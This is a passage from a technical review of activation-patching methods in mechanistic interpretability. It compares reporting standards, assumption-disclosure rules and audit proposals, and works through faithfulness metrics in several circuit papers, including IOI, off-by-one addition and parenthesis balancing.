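A circuit could pass every check and still work differently from the researcher's description. The controls test whether components matter, and whether they matter more than a suitable comparison, but not what they compute. For example, two explanations of the IOI task could involve the same heads but differ on whether those heads pass on a name or its position. To tell them apart, the researcher needs prompts on which they predict different results.

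Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has the same limit, since a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Passing the test also does not show that the circuit is complete, that the model has no other route to the answer, or that it would use the same components on differently worded prompts. Any stronger claim depends on assumptions about the model and the interventions, which the researcher has to state and defend separately.

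## What a paper should disclose

Researchers have proposed different ways to improve the reporting of patching experiments. Miller and colleagues want researchers to describe their procedure precisely. Lin and Liu want them to state the assumptions that connect their measurements to their causal claims. Lan and colleagues want published results to stay open to audit, so that replications and criticism accumulate in one place. A paper can follow one of these proposals without following the others. For example, researchers might publish all their code without explaining why a high recovery score supports the mechanism they describe.

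### A worked methods statement

The six-part specification from Miller and colleagues covers the ablation, but readers also need to know the prompts, the scoring and the statistics. The sentence "We used activation patching to measure how much each head contributes to IOI" could describe at least 12 different experiments, because it leaves open which of two directions, two ways of changing the names and three metrics were used.

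The statement below is an illustration that combines recommendations from several sources. The experiment and its numbers are made up.

| Item | Illustrative statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Restoring certain heads moves GPT-2 small towards the right name on these prompts. We do not claim to have found the whole circuit. |
| Prompts | We generated 600 prompt pairs from 15 templates, half ABBA and half BABA, using only single-token names. |
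| Exclusions | We removed 8 pairs on which the model preferred the wrong name in the clean or corrupted run. An appendix gives the results with these pairs included. |
| Contrast | The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. We repeated the sweep with the first two names replaced instead. |
| Source and destination | We copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run (denoising). |
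| Component | We patched the output of one attention head at a time, and ran every patch exactly. |
| Positions | We patched all token positions together. |
| Replacement value | We used the same head's activation at the same position in the matched clean prompt. |
| Metric | We used the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the last position, scaled so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. We also report each logit and the KL divergence. |
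| Averaging | We averaged the logit differences over pairs and then calculated the score. A histogram shows the change in logit difference for each pair. |
| Uncertainty | We selected the 10 heads with the largest effects on 300 pairs and measured them again on the other 292. The intervals are 95% bootstrap intervals, corrected for 10 tests. |
| Controls | Patching a run into itself changed nothing beyond rounding. Patches before the second "John" had no effect. We also copied in activations from unrelated prompts. |
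| Code and data | The repository contains the code, library versions, model checkpoint, random seeds, prompt pairs and results for every pair. |

Most of these entries record decisions the researcher has to make anyway, so writing them down takes little work, but the second contrast and some of the controls need extra runs.

For a confirmatory test, researchers should also report whether the patch overwrites the circuit or everything outside it, whether it acts on nodes or edges, and how large the circuit is. If they use mean ablation, they should identify the prompts used to compute the mean. If they used gradient estimates in the search, they should report how many of those estimates they checked with exact patching.

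### The assumptions behind a causal claim

In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed a disclosure rule based on a convention in econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that identify it. An effect is identified if the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. The rule does not require any particular causal framework. It has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
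2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy in the abstract.
3. Include a numbered section of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each one.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

In their introduction, Lin and Liu ask authors to "test or stress" at least one core assumption. The full rule covers every core assumption but is easier to satisfy, because authors can comply by describing a possible counterexample, without running a new experiment.

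Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching. Circuit completeness means the patched components account for all the causal pathways. Pathway exclusivity means the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant. Metric sufficiency means the metric reflects the property the researcher cares about.

Their templates for authors list each assumption with the evidence for it, results that could falsify it, and the consequences if it fails. The table applies this format to the IOI circuit, with illustrative entries based on the experiments described earlier.

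| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would count against it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness | Removing random sets or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the full model similarly | Removing some other set affects them very differently | Claim that these heads contribute, but not that they are the whole circuit |
| Pathway exclusivity | The patched activations come from ordinary, closely matched prompts | A head that does little in both unpatched runs becomes active in the patched run | Describe a way to change the output, which may not be the model's usual mechanism |
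| Metric sufficiency | Other metrics pick out mostly the same heads | The logit difference recovers while both names stay unlikely | Limit the claim to the model's preference between the two names |

Two of these assumptions fail in known cases. The most damaging removals that Wang and colleagues found are evidence against completeness, and the backup heads violate exclusivity when an experimenter noises the name movers. An assumptions section in the original IOI paper would probably have led to a narrower claim.

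Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not addressing the parallel-pathway concern that Makelov and colleagues raised. This is unfair, because Makelov and colleagues published after Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, although they did not present it as an assumption behind their claim.

Lin and Liu summarise their argument as "validation is not identification". A patch effect or faithfulness score describes what happened under an intervention, and more than one mechanism may be compatible with the same result. In the subspace patching illusion, for example, the trained MLP direction had a real effect on the output, but this did not show that the model normally uses that direction.

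Some validation tests, such as the completeness test in the IOI paper, do address an assumption. Authors still need to say which assumption each test addresses and which assumptions they have not tested.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A few months earlier, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, made a related proposal. They ask researchers to specify three things:

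- **The estimand**, which is the quantity they want to know. An example is the average change in logit difference when head 9.9 gets its clean output back.
- **The intervention class**, which is the set of manipulations they allow, such as replacing single heads' outputs with values from matched prompts.
- **The equivalence class**, which contains all the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. A head that passes on a name and a head that passes on its position may belong to the same class until the prompts separate them.

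Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to compare claims with evidence. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case. They place activation patching on the middle rung because it can show that changing a set of components shifts the output on average, but not that those components are necessary or that no other set could do the same. A paper therefore needs more evidence to claim that "head 9.9 performs the task" than to claim that "restoring head 9.9 raises the logit difference on these prompts".

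To apply Lin and Liu's rule, authors can settle the wording of a claim first, then list only the assumptions it requires. A claim to have found "the circuit" requires the circuit to be complete, but the narrower claim about head 9.9 doesn't, because the experiment measured exactly that effect.

Joshi and colleagues seem too strict about necessity, which they treat as a counterfactual claim that patching alone cannot establish. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with a component overwritten and see whether the answer changes. This settles whether the component is necessary for that prompt and that replacement value. It is much harder to show that the component would be necessary under any reasonable replacement, or that the mechanism is unique.

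They also provide a one-page checklist on which authors state the estimand, the rung of their method and the rung of their claim, and check that the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's. Authors then list alternative explanations, robustness tests and the limits of the claim.

The checklist has some inconsistencies. It places activation patching on the middle rung and interchange interventions on the highest, although many papers use the two names for the same operation. It also treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the same paper's coding guide puts "encodes" on the highest rung. Authors would do better to describe the intervention and the claim in full than to rely on these labels.

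### Keeping results open to audit

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small neural networks learn operations on mathematical groups. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because they used different methods.

One proposal is to complement peer review with continuous reviewing on a shared online platform. Researchers would post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and comments on individual plots. They could also propose a guideline, link to experiments that support or contradict it, and revise it as evidence accumulates. Professional auditors could draw on these discussions when choosing their standards.

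The IOI circuit shows why this could be useful. Lan and colleagues point to an online comment about a retest of the circuit with causal scrubbing, another method of testing interpretability hypotheses. The retest recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, and the commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the original paper would not know about the retest.

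Lan and colleagues recommend using several prompt distributions and outline a ten-step audit for activation patching. The auditor defines the behaviour, collects the code and data, and inspects the prompts, corruption, metric and patched components. The auditor then measures the clean and corrupted baselines, reproduces some of the results, tries alternative settings and reviews the causal interpretation. The auditor can do this only if the original researchers release the model version, code, prompts, seeds and metrics.

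Lan and colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The prompts, corruption and baselines pass the audit, and a small reproduction gives similar results. But the study measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several apparently important components have little or even negative effect, so they reject the central claim.

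This verdict also depends on what the study claimed. If the two labels shared nearly all the probability, the probability of "urgent" could rise on a prompt only if the logit difference rose too. The disagreement between the two metrics therefore suggests that the patches also took probability from other tokens. A component with this effect may help the model answer with one of the labels, even if it doesn't help the model choose the right one. The audit correctly rejects the claim about choosing the right label, but always preferring logit difference could hide the other effect.

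Lan and colleagues cite rules from other fields as precedents. One is MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), a 2001 standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. It specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their results. They also cite GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence, and a set of programming rules for safety-critical C++ code.

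MIAME is the closest match for the methods statement above because it concerns what researchers report. Minimum reporting rules for patching would likewise require a paper to name its replacement value but would not prescribe one. Lan and colleagues mention MIAME only briefly and offer no evidence that it made microarray studies easier to reproduce, so the comparison shows that a field can agree on minimum reporting rules but not how much they help.

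### What software and evaluation frameworks cover

Software can record many of these details automatically. CircuitKIT, a library Seth and colleagues released in 2026, saves each discovered circuit with its task, model, search method, level of detail, component scores and search settings. It writes evaluation results to a separate file that other programs can read. If the clean and corrupted scores are too close, it marks the normalised score as invalid instead of printing an extreme number.

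Before the search begins, CircuitKIT can also check whether paired prompts have equal token lengths, whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the logit difference gives a usable signal. By default, its template system drops pairs of unequal length when it has a tokenizer. A paper that uses this setting should report how many pairs the system dropped.

Automatic records can still leave out information that readers need. Seth and colleagues show a printed summary for a circuit found in GPT-2 small on IOI, with a patching score of 0.97 and an ablation score of 0.33. In a validation experiment with the same model, task, search method and level of detail, the scores were 1.00 and 0.70. The validation experiment used zero ablation, with 256 prompts to find the circuit and another 256 to test it. The printed summary omits the number of prompts and the replacement value, so readers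 cannot tell from it why one ablation score is less than half the other.

A saved settings file can also omit details needed to reproduce a run. The example in the CircuitKIT paper specifies the model, task, search method and number of examples, but leaves the random seed, metric and replacement value to the software's defaults. A reader would also need the exact library version to reproduce that run.

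Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a broader evaluation framework for mechanistic interpretability. They ask researchers to report on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures for a patching study |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether estimated importance scores match the effects of real interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components explain |
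| Stability | Whether the findings survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the model |

Researchers should define the scope and baselines first, then report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results and unexplained behaviour. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only valid ones, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

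Even a paper that reports every dimension has to give its formulas. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 30% without the circuit, and to 60% without a random set of components of the same size. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost, which gives 0.67. Li and Subramani first account for the damage from the random set, which gives 0.33. Barez and colleagues also recommend a comparison with random components, but they keep it separate from the score. Their definition also doesn't specify the replacement value, so two papers could use the same formula and get scores that are hard to compare.

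### Objections and enforcement

Checklists can give false assurance. A paper can satisfy every item and still use a poor contrast, and a section on assumptions can become boilerplate. The researchers who made these proposals recognise this risk. Lan and colleagues say that passing an audit should be only one consideration in judging a study, and Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

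That distinction may be hard to apply consistently. Two people who coded papers for Lin and Liu agreed only 57% of the time on how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, partly because they disagreed on whether informal remarks about limitations counted. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models classify the strength of claims in interpretability papers. Agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Reviewers would need worked examples and might still disagree.

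Lin and Liu's rule exempts papers that avoid causal language, so authors could escape the requirement by writing more vaguely. The exemption makes little sense for activation patching, which is an intervention even if the paper never uses the word "cause".

Standards introduced too early could lock in poor choices. If the field had standardised its methods in 2022, it might have required Gaussian noise as the corruption method and probability as the metric, the combination used in the best-known study of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda recommended against both as defaults a year later. Requiring researchers only to report their corruption method and metric would have made the problem easier to find without making it harder to fix. Lan and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing minimal guidelines that researchers can revise at any time.

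There is no single correct ablation, which is another reason to regulate reporting more than method. CircuitKIT can report results for several replacement values, but this also lets researchers emphasise the most flattering score. They can reduce that risk by stating in advance which replacement value fits their question and publishing the other results as well.

There is little sign that anyone enforces these proposals. Lin and Liu recommend that the major machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML add their rule to submission checklists, but they do not report that any has done so. Lan and colleagues write that the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to auditing, and their own platform has yet to attract users. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret their output, but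 does not specify a method.

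## How far later circuit papers follow the advice

Researchers patched activations in many different ways before anyone published a guide. Miller and colleagues applied their six-part specification to seven works from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two matched on all six parts. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Work | Components | Unit patched | Token positions | What the test overwrites |
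|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Nodes | All | The circuit, with clean activations |
| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Nodes | Specific | The circuit, with clean activations |
| IOI (2022) | Heads | Nodes to test, paths to search | Specific | Everything else, with means |
| Automated search (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | All | Everything else, with corrupted activations |
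| Python docstrings (2023) | Heads | Nodes | All to test, specific to search | The circuit, with clean activations |
| Date ranges (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | All | Everything else, with corrupted activations |
| Athletes' sports (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Specific | Everything else, with corrupted activations |

Some of these differences are small. The date-range and athlete studies differ only in token positions, and the date-range study differs from the automated search only in that it patches paths instead of edges. Six of the seven studies copied activations from another run, one used mean activations, and none used zeros.

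The comparison leaves out the metric, on which the works also differ. The automated search used KL divergence, the docstring study checked whether the right answer was among the top few tokens, and the date-range study used a measure designed for its task.

All seven works had appeared by the end of 2023, the year Zhang and Nanda published their guide. They are therefore a baseline for judging later papers, and their variety does not show that researchers ignored the advice.

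### What Lin and Liu's audit counted

Lin and Liu checked whether papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One person coded ten papers, three of which concern circuits or patching. The others cover sparse autoencoders (which split activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract state a causal claim and its identification strategy? | 0 do |
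| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | 0 do, 6 discuss assumptions in part, 4 do not state any |
| Does the paper include a test that could falsify its assumptions? | 0 do, 3 have only a sensitivity analysis, 7 have neither |
| Does a validation score stand in for a statement of assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that the counts cannot be used to estimate how common these practices are. Some of the codes also look doubtful when checked against the original papers. For example, the audit lists the IOI paper among the seven with no falsifiability evidence. But Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals, which tested their completeness claim, and the claim partly failed. Recoding this paper would reduce the seven to six.

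The audit's account of the subspace patching illusion is also inaccurate. Lin and Liu write that activating an orthogonal direction produced the same change in behaviour as the original patch. But in the MLP experiment by Makelov and colleagues, the disconnected part of the direction had no effect by itself. The audit's other descriptions need checking against the original papers before anyone relies on them.

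In an extension to 30 papers, two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30. Abstracts rarely mention such a section, so the count would probably have been close to zero even if some papers had one. Lin and Liu treat the 0 of 30 as their most robust result, but the 0 of 10 is better evidence because the coder also searched the main text.

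The coders' 57% agreement on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions looks weaker still after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa on this question was 0.26, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 42% of the papers by chance alone. When another coder relabelled the 30 papers, kappa against the settled labels was only 0.08.

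Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Under the stricter rule, 2 of the 7 activation patching papers did this, as did 17 of the other 23. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on patching illusions has made researchers in this area more careful, but seven abstracts are too few to confirm that.

These counts don't measure whether researchers swap tokens, use logit difference or try a second replacement value. Papers describe those practices only in their methods sections and appendices.

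### Four papers from 2025

Four papers from 2025 show how varied the methods still are. The papers were hand-picked, so counts from them illustrate practice but are not estimates of how common each method is.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies how models learn from examples to add 1 to every sum. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies why models write the wrong number of closing parentheses. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* compares the circuits a model uses for sums of different lengths. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster approximation to patching and compares it with exact patching on IOI.

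| Paper | Corrupted prompt | Direction | Score for a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Function Induction and Task Generalization* | The same sums with ordinary answers | Noising | Normalised logit difference |
| Rai and colleagues | One opening parenthesis replaced by a token containing two | Noising | Relative change in probability |
| *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* | Another sum with the same numbers of digits | Noising | KL divergence, token by token |
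| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | The same sentence with the names swapped | Noising | Change in logit difference |

All four papers follow Zhang and Nanda's advice to use a second prompt instead of adding noise to the embeddings, but only two score components by logit difference. All four also use noising, which means patching activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. This agreement means less than it seems to, because in the studies of altered sums and swapped names both prompts have a correct answer, so the direction of patching depends only on which prompt the researchers call clean.

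The names for the two runs also still cause confusion. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* uses "base" for the prompt that supplies the activations, while papers on interchange interventions use it for the prompt that receives them.

Readers may interpret a paper's results differently once they know how it made its corrupted prompt. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* patches between sums with the same numbers of digits. An edge that only tracks the length of the numbers would carry similar values in both runs and get a low score. The study compares how the model handles sums of different lengths, but it could therefore miss the components that recognise the length.

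Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say they create the corrupted prompt by swapping the subject and indirect object. This could mean exchanging the names throughout the sentence or only in the second clause. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these two contrasts trace different information, so printing one example pair would help. The experiment uses 100 prompt pairs from three templates, all of which put the original names in the BABA order. Since Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores higher on BABA sentences than on ABBA ones, testing both orders would be more informative.

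Papers that cite a guide do not always follow it. Rai and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Nanda but score components in a way that Zhang and Nanda found to exaggerate effects. In its methods section, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* cites earlier patching studies rather than either guide, but it uses closely matched prompts, logit difference, several replacement values and a comparison with random heads.

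*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* cites Heimersheim and Nanda for its design and Miller and colleagues for the warning that circuits depend on the metric and the cutoff. It therefore gives every edge a continuous importance score instead of deciding which edges are in the circuit. This removes the cutoff, but the scores still depend on the metric and the ablation.

### Off-by-one addition

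In the off-by-one task, the model sees examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and should complete "3+3=" with "7". The corrupted prompt has ordinary sums, so its answer is "6". The researchers used path patching to find the heads in Gemma-2 9B responsible for the extra 1, and identified six that they call function induction heads.

With 16 examples in the prompt, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Ablating the identified heads restored ordinary addition in every case, whether their outputs were replaced with values from the matched prompt, with means or with zeros. Ablating six random heads had little effect. The means came from 100 ordinary sums, so they lacked the extra 1 just as the matched prompts did, which makes zero ablation the most independent of the three checks.

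The researchers also found function induction heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and ablating them restored ordinary addition in these models too. In Gemma-2, they tested the original six heads on other altered tasks. On shifted multiple-choice answers and a letter cipher, the model kept some of the altered behaviour without these heads, so other components must contribute to it.

The test of the whole circuit is harder to interpret. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports the circuit's faithfulness as 78.4% and gives the logit differences used to calculate it. The table reverses the sign of these differences, so a positive number means a preference for the off-by-one answer.

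| Run | Off-by-one answer minus ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| Full model, ordinary sums | −7.17 |
| Full model, off-by-one sums | 1.26 |
| Circuit, off-by-one sums | −0.56 |

The circuit closes 6.61 logits of the 8.43-logit gap between the two full-model runs, or 78.4%. But its logit difference is still negative, so on average it gives the ordinary answer a higher logit. Wang and colleagues' definition divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives the same circuit a score of −0.56 / 1.26, or −44%.

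The two formulas have different zero points. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a score of zero matches the model's behaviour on ordinary sums, where it strongly prefers the ordinary answer, whereas in Wang and colleagues' formula zero means no preference between the two answers. With these logit differences, a circuit prefers the off-by-one answer only if it scores above 85% on the first scale.

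The first scale fits the paper's aim, since the researchers wanted to explain the extra 1, not the addition itself. They also acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete. Adding six heads found in a further search raised the score to 89%, which would give an average logit difference of about 0.3 in favour of the off-by-one answer. Adding a seventh lowered the score to 82%, below the 85% needed to favour that answer. Readers can work this out only because the paper reports the three logit differences as well as the percentage.

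The circuit search had a weaker basis than the ablation test. To save compute, the researchers used prompts with only four examples, on which the model was 33% accurate. Many of the patched runs therefore used prompts where the model did not show the behaviour under study. Repeating the search on only the prompts that the model answered correctly would show whether this affected the choice of heads.

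### Balanced parentheses

Rai and colleagues asked seven models to finish lines of code such as "print(str(str(819" with the right number of closing parentheses. Their main method, RASteer, ranks heads by how reliably each one's direct output promotes the right token, then amplifies the best ones. They use the patching circuit as a comparison and describe it in an appendix.

The paper follows several common recommendations in preparing its experiments. It keeps only clean prompts that the model answered correctly and does not search for circuits on tasks where the model's accuracy was zero. It also tests each circuit on prompts with new numbers. The wording stays the same, so this test shows that the circuit works for new numbers but not whether it works for other kinds of code.

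To rank heads, they averaged the relative rise in the probability of a wrong answer w and a relative fall in the probability of the right answer r:

effect = ½ × [(P patched(w) − P clean(w)) / P clean(w) + (P clean(r) − P patched(r)) / P patched(r)]

Dividing by P clean(w) gives great weight to prompts where the wrong answer started out very unlikely. In this made-up example, the patched probabilities are the same for both prompts.

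| Prompt | P(r), clean → patched | P(w), clean → patched | Effect score | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 14.75 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The effect on prompt A is about 2.5 times the effect on prompt B when measured by logit difference, but nearly 12 times when measured by the probability score. An average over many prompts could therefore depend mostly on a few like prompt A.

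For faithfulness, they used the logit of the correct token divided by the highest logit in the same run. If N is that ratio, then

faithfulness = (N circuit − N corrupted) / (N full model − N corrupted)

A circuit was accepted if its average faithfulness was at least 0.9, but a circuit can reach this score and still give the wrong answer. Faithfulness is calculated from N, the correct token's logit divided by the highest logit. Suppose these logits are 18 and 20 in the corrupted run, so N is 0.90. The full model answers the clean prompt correctly, so its N is 1. If the circuit gives the correct token a logit of 19.8 and a wrong token 20, its N is 0.99 and its faithfulness is (0.99 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.9. The logit difference between the correct token and the wrong one would be −0.2, which would reveal the error.

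The ratio also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the highest logit in the circuit's run is 10 and the correct token has 9.5. With the same corrupted run as before, faithfulness is 0.5. Adding 100 to every logit in every run leaves the predictions unchanged but raises faithfulness to 0.73. Scores for different models may therefore not be comparable.

The accepted circuits varied widely in size. All of them kept every MLP, so their size was measured by the number of attention heads kept, with each head counted separately at each token position. For GPT-2 small, one head at one position was enough when the answer was a single closing parenthesis, but three parentheses required 1,264 head positions. That is equivalent to keeping all 144 heads at nearly nine positions, which does little to narrow down where the computation happens.

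Rai and colleagues found that amplifying the heads from the circuit worked about as well as RASteer in models with over a billion parameters, but poorly in smaller ones. Better metrics might improve the ranking, but the two methods also select heads by different criteria, and a head that is necessary for passing information along can still disrupt the model when amplified. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying RASteer's ten best heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five circuit heads that act before the final token reduced it to 4%.

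In Pythia 6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads gave about 100% accuracy. This suggests that the two sets are redundant, so adding a denoising sweep would be useful, although amplifying a head is a different intervention from patching it.

### Why the methods still differ

Compute requirements explain some of the differences. The off-by-one study searched with short prompts for this reason, and Rai and colleagues searched only attention heads because including MLP neurons would have taken too much compute. They also tried gradient-based approximations, but these did not produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness.

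Methods that need less compute may reduce this problem. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the ordinary gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a model's output back through its layers. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, their estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. Both methods need the same number of passes through the model. The exact patching results used for comparison came from one kind of corrupted prompt and one metric, so a close match does not show that those choices were good.

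Precedent seems to explain the choice of metric better than compute does, since an extra metric adds almost no computation. Rai and colleagues took their effect score and faithfulness formula from an earlier study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues. The off-by-one study took its method and its tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality (whether every head is needed) from Wang and colleagues. Following an earlier paper makes results easier to compare with that paper, but also repeats its weaknesses. Default settings in benchmarks and software could have the same effect.

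A lack of paired prompts only partly explains why later papers depart from the advice. All four 2025 papers constructed pairs, including for code and arithmetic, although Rai and colleagues had to relax one of their filters for some models because no corrupted prompt passed it. In 2026, Lu and colleagues used Gaussian noise for factual recall, even though Zhang and Nanda had already assembled swapped pairs for that kind of task. A lack of pairs is a more convincing explanation for long passages and damaged text, where equal token lengths are harder to arrange.

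Other differences come from the questions that researchers ask. A study of the extra 1 in off-by-one addition should keep ordinary addition the same in both prompts, while a study of how a model adds should vary it. No common method would suit both studies, and none would suit both choosing heads to amplify and tracing how information moves.

### Choices without an agreed standard

The following table lists choices on which these papers, and others discussed earlier, still differ.

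| Choice | Settings in use |
|---|---|
| What to change in the prompt | IOI studies swap the two names, repeat the other name, add a third name or use three new names |
| Which prompts to keep | Rai and colleagues kept only those the model answered correctly; *Function Induction and Task Generalization* searched at 33% accuracy |
| Which components to search | Heads only in both of those papers; edges between heads and MLPs in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* |
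| How to score a component | Logit difference, relative probability or KL divergence |
| When a component counts | An effect above 2% of the gap, two standard deviations from the mean, enough heads to reach a target score, or no cutoff |
| What to write in when ablating | A matched prompt's activation, a random prompt's, a mean, zeros or a trained constant |
| What zero faithfulness means | The corrupted run's behaviour, or no preference between the answers |
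| What score is good enough | Rai and colleagues required 0.9; other papers report a figure without setting a target |

Researchers could standardise some of these choices without limiting what anyone studies. Scores would be easier to compare if everyone defined zero faithfulness the same way or reported the logit differences behind each percentage. The corrupted prompt and the replacement value would be harder to standardise because they determine which part of the model's behaviour the experiment tests.
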